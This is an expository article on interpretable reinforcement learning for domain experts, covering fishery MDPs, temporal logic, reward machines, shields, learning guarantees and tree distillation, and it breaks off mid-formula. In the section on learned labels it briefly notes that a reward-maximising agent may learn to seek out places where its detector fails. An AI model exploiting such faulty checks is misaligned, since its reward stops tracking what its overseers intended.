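# Making reinforcement learning agents understandable to domain experts through user-specified logic

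## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act over a sequence of steps. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number that scores the result. It gradually shifts towards actions that bring a higher total score. Engineers have used the method for games, robot control and energy storage, and researchers have proposed it for medical treatment and for managing wild populations. Training produces a rule for choosing actions. In most current systems that rule is encoded in a neural network as thousands or millions of numbers, which nobody can read as they would a written protocol.

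Understanding an agent hardly matters in a video game, but a fisheries biologist or an intensive-care doctor has to answer for the decision and usually knows things about the task that the agent's reward leaves out. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that such omissions are why we need understandable systems. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. They see no need for explanation when a system's errors do little harm or long use has shown that it works.

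Researchers have tried two broad remedies, both involving domain experts, people who know the field in which the agent acts but need not know machine learning or formal logic. One is to put policies into a form that the expert can inspect, and to let the expert choose among them. The other is to let the expert state goals and rules in a language with exact meaning, which the learning algorithm must take into account.

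### A fishery as a Markov decision process

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) uses fishing quotas as its introductory example. Each year a manager observes the size of the fish stock (the state) and sets a quota (the action). The catch is the reward. The remaining fish then grow and breed, partly by chance, which determines next year's state.

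A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may fix one action per state or give probabilities over several. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual definitions of two expected returns under a policy. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards.

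A fishery with only two stock levels makes this concrete. Suppose that fishing a high stock yields 10 units and leaves the stock low, that fishing a low stock yields 3 and keeps it low, and that waiting yields nothing but guarantees a high stock next year. Let γ be 0.9. A manager who fishes every year gets a value of 30 from the low state (3 divided by 1 − 0.9). A manager who fishes only when the stock is high gets 47.4 from the same state, which is the best anyone can do. Under that better policy the action values are:

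| Stock | Q of fishing | Q of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| High | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| Low | 45.6 | 47.4 |

Taking the larger number in each row recovers the policy of fishing when the stock is high and waiting when it is low. The two values at low stock are fairly close, and the better choice there depends on the discount factor γ, which reflects how much the manager cares about the future. If γ falls below 3/7, fishing every year becomes the better policy.

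An agent that does not know these numbers can learn them. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, every entry starts at some guess, and after each step the agent updates the entry it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. If all entries start at zero and α is 0.5, the first catch from a high stock raises its entry to 5. After many more visits, the table reaches the values above. A small table like this is about the simplest policy a person can understand by looking at it, as *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out.

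Real fisheries do not fit in such a table because stock size is continuous, species interact, and the manager sees only a survey estimate of the stock. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, or uses one to represent the policy directly.

### Why a neural policy is hard to read

Fisheries managers had policies long before neural networks, and most of these can be written in one line. Under constant escapement, the manager leaves a fixed amount of fish in the water and takes the rest. In the model that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues use, the target is 0.5, so the quota is the stock minus 0.5, or zero if the stock is below 0.5. Under constant mortality, the manager takes the same fraction every year. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) describes a precautionary rule with three parameters: two reference points for stock size,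 and the share of the stock that boats may take once it is plentiful. People can argue about rules like these. For example, *Pretty darn good control* (2023) notes that constant escapement reduces the catch to zero in poor years, which never happens under constant mortality, and anyone can check this drawback against the formula.

A neural policy for the same fishery also takes in the stock and outputs a quota, but it computes the quota through layers of weighted sums. The problem, according to Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) in *STL*, is that the parameters have no meaning, or lose it quickly with distance from the input and output layers. Unlike the 0.5 in the escapement rule, which is an amount of fish, a weight in the middle of a network does not represent an amount of anything.

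Such a policy is sometimes readable. With a single input, one can plot quota against stock, as Lapeyrolerie and colleagues did, but this doesn't work with ten inputs. Specialists can also examine the inside of the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban plans internally. They searched its activations for concepts useful in planning, examined how plans formed there, and then altered those activations to check that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. This is careful research on a single agent, and a fisheries office could hardly do it before setting next year's quota.

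### A readable policy and an explanation of an opaque one

Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws a distinction that later work has adopted. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, while explainability comes from analyzing a trained model from outside, usually through a second model or a summary. A policy stored as a readable tree, program, rule set or short formula is therefore interpretable, whereas a chart of which inputs mattered most to a network's last decision is an explanation. Explanations can be local (why this quota this year?) or global (how does the agent behave in general?), a division that *TREX* (2026) also uses.

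*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the strongest case against relying on explanations. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be that model, making the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user generally cannot tell where. Even an explanation that reaches the same predictions may use different inputs. Her evidence concerns one-off predictions from structured data, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and does not show whether simple models do as well as black boxes at sequential control. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more favorable to after-the-fact explanations, which he thinks can carry useful information without showing how the model works.

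In reinforcement learning, the same model can be either the agent's policy or an explanation of it, depending on how it is used. Distillation trains a small readable policy, often a decision tree, to imitate a neural one. If the tree then sets the quotas, it is the policy, and whatever a person reads in it is what the agent does. But if the network still sets the quotas, the tree is only an explanation, and Rudin's objection applies in full.

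A policy's readability depends on more than its form. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the inputs must also be meaningful, since a person learns little from a tree that branches on individual pixels. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) adds that the policy must be justifiable within the domain, a requirement experts will probably recognise. For example, a rule to fish harder as the stock collapses would be easy to read, but any biologist would suspect a mistake.

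### Simulatability, validation, trust and reliance

Simulatability is how well a person given the policy can work out what the agent will do. Under Lipton's strict definition, the person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He notes that this depends on both the length of the calculation for one decision and the size of the whole model. A decision tree with thousands of branches may need only a dozen comparisons for any one case, yet nobody could hold all of it in mind. He therefore denies that trees or rule lists are inherently readable, and thinks a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. Recent work often uses the term more loosely. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations, which a person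 might manage without following any of the model's arithmetic.

In sequential tasks, knowing a policy's rule may not be enough to predict its long-term effects. Calculating this year's quota from the escapement rule takes one subtraction, but predicting whether the rule will close the fishery three years running requires a model of how fish breed, which the policy does not contain.

Engineers distinguish validation from verification. NASA, the US space agency, uses verification to answer "Was the end product realized right?" and validation to answer "Was the right end product realized?" Verifying a learning agent means checking that it meets its specification, which states, in a language with exact semantics, what the agent must achieve or avoid. Validation means judging whether the specification, or the policy, matches what the person wants. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) apply both checks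 to requirements as well as products, which is useful here because an expert can validate a specification before anyone has trained an agent. For example, a computer may be able to verify that a policy obeys the requirement "never fish when the stock is below 0.5", but only people can decide whether 0.5 is the right limit, or notice that an agent that never fishes also obeys it.

Trust and reliance are easily confused. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when things are uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the agent does or advises. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also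 sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

People can trust or rely on a system too much. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and cite pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over while it flew their Airbus into the ground. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Users could therefore have unwarranted trust in a sound policy if they trust it because its interface is well designed, though this trust is harmless for now.

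A person can have almost any one of these without the others. A manager can apply the escapement rule by hand without asking whether the underlying model left out a predator. A regulator can approve a neural policy after years of good trials without knowing how it works. Lee and See argue that trust guides people mainly where full understanding is impractical. Someone who reads a bad policy and understands it should trust it less, so a fall in trust can mean that the readable format helped them understand the policy.

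### Where a user's logic can enter

Users can first shape an agent's behavior by defining its goal. They can write the reward function themselves, or they can state what should happen and in what order, using temporal logic (a formal language for sequences of events) or a reward machine (an automaton that tracks progress on a task and gives reward accordingly).

The user can also supply rules while the agent learns. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) lists several ways to apply such advice: as bonuses and penalties in the reward, as preferences in the action values, in the final choice of action, or in the policy itself. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the algorithm computes where its policy is most uncertain and sends a limited number of queries to an expert, who answers with soft constraints.

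Where a rule is placed can affect whether the agent follows it. Suppose the user of the two-level fishery wants no fishing at low stock, and γ is 0.3, which gives little weight to future rewards. If the reward includes a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the rule, the best policy still fishes every year; the penalty has to exceed about 0.7 before waiting is better. Removing fishing from the actions permitted at low stock works at any γ. A rule in the reward can be outweighed by other rewards, and the user may not realise that this has happened.

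After training, the user can choose among finished policies. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) uses a bank of policies trained in advance, which takes fewer resources than retraining an agent for each person. When objectives conflict, such as increasing total catch and reducing the risk of closure, the natural set to offer is the Pareto front, the policies that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Choosing a policy takes less effort than writing a formula, but it limits the user to the policies offered.

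Finally, the user can edit a policy, for instance by raising the escapement target from 0.5 to 0.6. This is practical only if the policy is readable. Any assurance from training or proof no longer applies after the edit, so someone has to test the policy again.

### What the evidence has to show

Any method meant to help experts understand and control an agent raises three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. Can experts read the policy or specification well enough to predict the agent's behaviour and spot faults? Can they use it to bring the agent closer to what they wanted? Do they trust the agent appropriately and work better with it?

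Proofs can cover every case their assumptions allow, which no experiment can do, but they don't show whether a person understood the formula. Simulation experiments measure a policy's reward and how often it breaks a rule, but they need a proxy for readability. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, rewrite each policy as plain step-by-step code, then measure the time to compute one action and the size of the program in bytes, which roughly correspond to Lipton's two burdens. These measures take little effort and are repeatable, but they would barely change if someone replaced every variable name with nonsense. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies chiefly where experiments with people have already validated them. Some researchers now use language models in place of human readers, but a language model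 may predict the right output without using the explanation.

Controlled experiments with people can isolate the effect of a format or a tool. The usual task is forward simulation, in which participants see a policy and a situation and predict the action. *ReShap* (2026) uses a task of this kind and a separate one in which participants watch clips of two agents and rate their trust on a five-point scale. Keeping the measures separate is sensible, but a rating alone captures attitude. Assessing calibration also requires comparing the rating with how well each agent plays. Most participants in this type of research are lay people doing simplified tasks. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 studies of appropriate reliance used novices. It is uncertain how well their results apply to a biologist with twenty years in one fishery, whose results could differ in either direction.

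Doshi-Velez and Kim regard studies with professionals on their own kind of task as the most direct test. These studies are expensive, so samples tend to be small, and researchers often replace the real decision with a written case that puts nobody at risk. Case reports from working laboratories and field programmes involve real stakes. They can show that particular people in a particular place were able to use a method, but without a comparison group they rarely show whether the readable policy or the stated rule made the difference, or whether a capable team would have done equally well without it.

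## What can be stated and proved with temporal logic and reward machines

An ordinary reward function scores one step at a time, but many of experts' requirements concern the order of events or a whole period. A chemist wants the instrument to run after the sample goes in, and a fisheries manager wants the stock to stay above its limit every year. Temporal logics can express such requirements exactly, which makes it possible to prove that a policy meets a requirement, or that for some requirements no learning algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed amount of training.

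### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, starts from atomic propositions. These are statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the rover is in the hazard zone". A robot's raw state contains nothing like that, only coordinates or camera pixels. A labelling function L fills the gap by mapping each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. A path through the environment then becomes a trace, which is a sequence of label sets. Formulas combine propositions with logical and temporal operators:

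| Formula | Holds at step i of a trace if |
|---|---|
| a (a proposition) | a is in the label set at step i |
| ¬φ (not) | φ does not hold at step i |
| φ ∧ ψ (and) | φ and ψ both hold at step i |
| X φ (next) | φ holds at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at every step j ≥ i |

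The operators F and G are shorthand, with F φ standing for "true U φ" and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. LTL traces are infinite by convention, which greatly affects learning.

Nested operators give useful patterns, several of which appear in a tutorial by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. GF charger requires a robot to keep returning to its charger forever. FG upright requires a pendulum to eventually become upright and stay upright. G(request ⇒ F response) requires a response after every request, but it is looser than the English suggests. It sets no deadline, so a response ten years later satisfies the formula, and it also holds on any trace without requests.

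With an LTL goal, the value of a policy is the probability that the trace it produces satisfies the formula. The agent therefore maximises this probability rather than a sum of rewards.

### Signal temporal logic and its robustness score

LTL has no direct way to mention quantities or durations. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the propositions with thresholds on measured quantities and attaches a time window to each temporal operator. A fisheries manager could write

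G[0,4](stock ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,4](stock ≥ 0.8)

to require that the stock stays at or above 0.5 for the next four years and reaches 0.8 at some point during them.

STL also has a robustness score, which measures how comfortably a signal satisfies a formula or how badly it violates it. The score of a threshold is the margin by which the signal clears it. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "eventually" takes the largest score in the window, and "always" takes the smallest. For φ U ψ, one takes each moment in the window, finds the smaller of ψ's score there and φ's lowest score up to then, and keeps the best result. A positive total means that the signal satisfies the formula and a negative one that it does not. Suppose five yearly surveys give these stocks:

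| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Margin over 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Margin over 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The "always" part scores 0.05, the "eventually" part 0.10, and the whole formula 0.05. The plan succeeds narrowly, with its smallest margin in year 1.

A graded score like this gives a learning algorithm more information than a yes or no, but it depends only on the worst moment. A policy that raised the stock in every year except year 1 would score no better. The score also compares margins in different units. If the manager adds a minimum catch of 1,000 tonnes, a margin of 200 tonnes will almost never be smaller than a margin of 0.05 in stock, so the catch requirement has almost no influence on the score until the policy breaks it. Somebody has to choose how to scale the margins,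 which means judging how important each requirement is, and a reader of the formula may easily miss that judgement.

### A rover's task as a formula and as a machine

Consider a rover on a strip of four squares. From left to right they are the hazard zone, a measuring bench, an empty square and a sampling site. The rover moves one square at a time. It picks up a sample whenever it arrives at the site and runs its instrument whenever it arrives at the bench. Its task is to collect a sample, then measure it, and never enter the hazard zone:

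F(sample ∧ X F measure) ∧ G ¬hazard

The first part requires the rover to collect a sample at some step and take a measurement at some later step. The second part requires it to stay out of the hazard zone at every step.

Another plausible formula for the ordering is (¬measure U sample) ∧ F measure, which adapts a sequencing pattern that Tumova and colleagues list. It forbids any measurement before the first sample. A rover that runs its instrument on an empty tray, then fetches a sample and measures it, satisfies the first formula but violates this one. Some chemists would want that blank reading for calibration, and others would object to it. The English sentence doesn't specify whether a blank reading is allowed, so whoever writes the formula has to decide.

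A reward machine can express the same task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define its simple form over a set P of propositions as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial one, and T is a set of terminal states. The function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the current label set and returns the next machine state. The function δᵣ takes the same inputs and returns a number, the reward. (In the general form, δᵣ returns a whole reward function for each machine state.) The rover's machine has two ordinary states and two terminal ones:

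| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no sample) | hazard | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | sample, no hazard | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (sample aboard) | hazard | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | measure, no hazard | done | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the rover starts on the empty square and goes left, right, right, left, left. The machine then runs as follows:

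| Step | Rover arrives at | Label set | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bench | {measure} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | empty square | { } | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | sampling site | {sample} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | empty square | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | bench | {measure} | u₁ → done | 1 |

The machine ignores the early measurement, as the first formula does. To enforce the stricter formula, the user would add an edge from u₀ to "failed" for a measurement without a sample.

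The formula and the machine still differ in how long the hazard rule applies. G ¬hazard applies forever, whereas the machine enforces the rule only until the measurement, when it stops. If the rover also has to drive home safely, the machine needs another state for the return trip.

Reward machines can express loops, conditions and tasks whose steps can be done in several orders. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that reward machines can express exactly the rewards that depend on history through a finite set of regular expressions (patterns that a finite automaton can recognise). A machine can therefore require three samples, with a state for each count, but it cannot count without a limit.

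### Combining the machine with the MDP

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action. The rover's task breaks this assumption, because the rover receives a reward of 1 for arriving at the bench with a sample and 0 for arriving without one. No fixed choice of one action per square completes the task, since a rover that always goes right from the empty square never measures anything, and one that always goes left never has a sample.

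The solution is to treat the pair (s, u), the rover's square and the machine's state, as the state of a larger MDP, known as the product. Learning then proceeds one step at a time:

1. The agent looks at the pair (s, u) and picks an action a.
2. The environment moves to s′ with its own probability p(s′ | s, a), which the agent need not know.
3. The labelling function reads off which propositions are true of that move.
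4. The machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, label) and pays r = δᵣ(u, label).
5. Q-learning updates the entry Q(s, u, a) by its usual rule, with (s′, u′) as the next state.

The only change to the algorithm is the extra u. With γ = 0.9, the entries for the empty square settle at these values:

| Pair | Q of left | Q of right |
|---|---|---|
| Empty square, no sample | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Empty square, sample aboard | 1.00 | 0.81 |

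The agent now goes right to fetch the sample and left to measure it. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original environment with its reward machine attached, so the best policy for one is the best for the other. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) places the construction in a wider class of reductions that preserve optimal policies and that an agent can simulate without knowing the transition probabilities.

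Because the agent can inspect the machine, it can also learn from what would have happened in other machine states. At step 1 above, the rover earned nothing for reaching the bench without a sample, but the machine's table shows that the same move would have earned 1 with a sample aboard. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learner one such experience for every machine state after each real step. They prove that tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also describe a faster method that learns a separate sub-policy for each transition of the machine, but it can settle on a worse policy. In their office example, the robot gets coffee from the nearest coffee machine even though using a more distant one would make the whole delivery shorter.

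Some LTL goals, such as "visit the charger again and again forever", do not fit this scheme because they have no final moment at which to give a reward. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine defined only over labels can capture this goal in every environment, even when the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. Algorithms for full LTL form the product with a different automaton, which accepts a trace if it passes through certain states infinitely often.

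### Splitting a specification into subtasks

A product MDP lets the agent learn the task but does not make learning easy. The rover gets no reward until it has finished, and with ten stages instead of two it might never reach the reward by chance. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) address this in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* by planning over the structure of the specification. Their language has four constructions: *achieve b*, *φ ensuring b*, *φ₁; φ₂* (one after the other) and *φ₁ or φ₂*. The rover's task is written as (achieve sample; achieve measure) ensuring clear-of-hazard.

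The DIRL algorithm first turns a specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space, such as "at the sampling site", and each edge is a subtask that leads from one region to the next while respecting the safety condition. The number of vertices grows only in proportion to the length of the specification. In the main example, an agent in a building of nine rooms must reach either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. The graph includes both routes, but there is no direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, and the agent has to find this out by trying because the graph does not show it.

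DIRL trains a neural policy for an edge, estimates the probability P that this policy succeeds, and gives the edge a weight of −log P. The weights along a route add up to −log of the product of the probabilities, so the route with the lowest total weight has the highest estimated chance of success. Suppose the two legs of the route through the top-left room each succeed 90% of the time, while those of the route through the bottom-right room succeed 95% and 50% of the time. The total weights are −log(0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21 and −log(0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74, so the algorithm chooses the top-left route, even though its first leg is less reliable.

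The search follows Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and trains an edge only when it needs the cost, so each policy trains from the states where the previous one leaves the agent. In 2021 results from simulated rooms and a simulated robot-arm task, the number of samples needed grew roughly linearly with the length of the specification, while competing methods' performance dropped quickly. Part of the method requires a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has already seen. A domain expert can read the overall plan as a short list of subtasks in their own terms, but the policy for each subtask is still an unreadable network.

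### Shields

The methods described so far penalize an agent for breaking a rule but don't prevent it from doing so. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' office environment, for example, stepping on a decoration ends the episode without reward, but a learning agent may do it many times before it stops. A shield sits between the agent and the environment and blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a stated rule.

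Building a shield requires a model of which moves are possible. The designer marks every state that breaks the rule, then marks every state where all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until there are no new states to mark. While the agent runs, the shield removes any action that could lead to a marked state. On the rover's strip, it removes "left" at the bench. The agent learns to choose among the remaining actions and can never enter the hazard zone.

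The repetition matters because danger often begins before the violation. Suppose the bench square is icy, so the rover may slide into the hazard zone whatever it does there. The procedure then marks the bench too, and the shield blocks "left" from the empty square. This keeps the rover safe, but it can never measure anything. An expert might prefer a small risk, but a strict shield does not allow one.

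The proof behind a shield requires a complete list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. If the designer did not know about the ice, the shield allows the move to the bench. Shields also enforce only "never" rules. A parked rover satisfies all of these, so the goal still has to come from a reward or a formula.

### Why finite training gives no general guarantee

Q-learning on the product converges in the limit, but this guarantees nothing about the policy after a finite amount of training. The usual stronger guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best one, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms with this property exist for discounted rewards.

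Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula has such an algorithm if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trace satisfies it. "True now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the hazard zone" do not, so the rover's formula does not either.

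Their argument starts from a pair of environments. The agent stands in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment the two actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, so the best policy has a value of 1 in both. But until the agent has seen one of the rare transitions, it has no information about which environment it is in and can only guess. This gives a lower bound on the number of samples:

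N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 22 samples if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues extended the bound to every formula that can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps. They also ran several existing algorithms on these environments and others, and the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

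Alur and colleagues reached the same conclusion for safety rules at about the same time. They explain that a tiny error in the model can change the probability of satisfying an LTL goal from 1 to 0. If a rover parked on a slope has no chance of slipping, it stays out of the hazard zone forever with probability 1, but if it has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping at each step, it eventually slips into the zone with probability 1. No amount of data can distinguish a slip probability of zero from every possible small one.

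Discounting avoids this fragility, but it changes the goal. The rover's machine gives a reward of 1 for success, and Q-learning maximises the discounted value of that reward rather than the probability of success. Suppose a safe route takes 100 steps and always succeeds, while a risky one takes 10 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the safe route has a discounted value of 0.37 and the risky one 0.55, so the agent takes the risky one. Any γ above about 0.994 would make it take the safe route in this example. But the γ required generally depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine gives the right policy for "eventually reach the goal" under all of them. This limit probably matters most to a domain expert, because it can't be seen in the machine's diagram.

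### What restores a guarantee

The simplest remedy is a deadline. "Collect and measure a sample within 200 steps, and stay out of the hazard zone during those steps" has a fixed horizon, so a PAC algorithm exists for it by Yang and colleagues' theorem. The deadline also removes the fragility, because a one-in-a-million chance of slipping per step leaves a 99.98% chance of surviving 200 steps. Many experts already have a natural deadline, such as the end of a field season or the length of a hospital stay. However, a policy that finishes at step 201 counts as a complete failure, and anything after the deadline is ignored.

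Guarantees are also possible if the user knows something about the environment, such as a lower limit on its non-zero transition probabilities. If p is known to be at least 0.001, the bound above stops growing. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the mixing time instead, which is roughly how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. An engineer may know such numbers for a machine she built, but an ecologist seems less likely to know the probability of the rarest event in a wetland.

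A third option is to change what the operators mean. Some researchers discount "eventually" and "always" or randomly limit how far ahead they reach, so that distant events count for little. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) establishes a general condition under which this kind of change works. Roughly, for any error the user will tolerate, it must be possible to compute how many steps determine the objective's value to within that error. Discounted reward meets this condition, but unbounded LTL does not. The user then has a guarantee for a formula that looks like the original but means something different.

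The most recent result covers training that never stops. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) study the goal of reaching a target state, to which other LTL goals reduce. Their algorithm works in stages. At stage k it guesses that the smallest transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both the permitted error and the permitted failure probability to the same value. If the true minimum is 0.01, the guess is low enough from stage 7 on. Once the permitted error is also smaller than the gap in value between the best policies and the next best, any policy within that error is optimal. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies after some finite stage. On standard benchmarks this happened quickly. However, the stage depends on the same unknown quantities as before, so a user cannot tell from the current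 policy whether training has passed it.

### Labels and intentions

All of these proofs take the labelling function as given. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, observe that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use a handwritten labelling function based on the simulator's internal data. That data includes the rover's exact position, whereas a real rover needs a classifier to decide whether its camera image shows a hazard.

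Li and colleagues train that classifier on labelled examples and then let the agent learn new tasks from rewards it computes itself. In a grid world and a simulated robotics domain, this worked for tasks absent from the examples. But as they point out, the agent is then solving a surrogate task, defined by the learned labels rather than the true ones. Small errors can matter a great deal because a reward machine has memory. If a detector wrongly reports a sample on 1% of steps, independently, the machine has a 63% chance of moving to "sample aboard" by mistake within 100 steps, and it never moves back. An agent that maximises reward may also learn to seek out the places where the detector fails.

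In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) go further and learn both the labels and the automaton from raw observations and rewards. Their agents generally outperformed agents with ordinary recurrent networks on simulated navigation tasks. In these experiments, they supplied the correct number of symbols in advance, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The approach is poorly suited to an expert who wants to state a goal, because the reward has to exist already and the learned symbols have no names.

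The formula may also differ from what the expert meant, and even specialists make this mistake. In one example, Tumova and colleagues translate "avoid the epoxy floor" as ¬G epoxy. By their own definitions, that formula requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some moment, so a policy could satisfy it with certainty and still spend most of its time on the epoxy. The intended rule is G ¬epoxy. Language models can now draft formulas from plain English, but someone still has to check the drafts for errors like this.

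Even a correct formula can change meaning depending on how the labels are recorded. The same example contains G(kitchen ⇒ X room), which requires the robot to visit the meeting room right after the kitchen. Tumova and colleagues add a new entry to the trace only when the labels change, so "next" means the next area the robot enters. They mention that other researchers read the labels at fixed intervals. If the labels were read every second, the formula would require the robot to be in the meeting room one second after any reading in the kitchen.

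## Simulation experiments on policies a person can read

A specification defines the goal, but the policy is usually still a neural network. Several groups have tried to produce policies in the form of decision trees, short programs and lists of logical rules, which a person can read from start to finish. They have tested these mostly in simulation, on video games, virtual robots and small control problems.

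### Distilling a network into a tree

The best-known way to turn a trained network into a decision tree is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2018. In their 2025 evaluation of readable policies, Kohler and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. The neural policy (the teacher) acts in the environment, and the algorithm records the states it visits.
2. The algorithm looks up the teacher's action in each of these states.
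3. It gives each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the gap between the teacher's value there and the value of the worst action.
4. It fits a decision tree to the weighted examples.
5. The new tree acts in the environment. The teacher labels the states that the tree reaches, and the algorithm fits another tree to everything collected so far.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds. When a small tree can't get every decision right, the weights push its mistakes toward the states where they do less harm. In the two-level fishery, the weight is 5.3 at high stock and 1.7 at low stock, so a tree that can't get both decisions right will get the low-stock one wrong.

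Letting the tree act matters because an imperfect copy drifts into situations that the teacher never visits, where it has no examples to follow. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows this with lists of threshold rules for landing a simulated spacecraft. Lists copied in a single pass crashed the spacecraft at every level of detail, even though the more detailed ones matched the teacher more closely in the states it visited. With the loop, the score rose from −201 for the coarsest list to 155 for the finest, while the teacher scored 221.

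The benefit of the weights is less clear. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) ran the loop with and without them in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. On the Atari game Pong, trees of the same size did equally well on average either way, which contradicts VIPER's original result. Their trees used a different kind of test and a different limit on size from VIPER's, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

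VIPER also comes with a guarantee, and Garrido-Merchán proves its equivalent for rule lists. Let R be the largest reward possible in one step, and ε the share of the teacher's (discounted) time spent in states where the copy would act differently. The copy's return then falls short of the teacher's by at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)²
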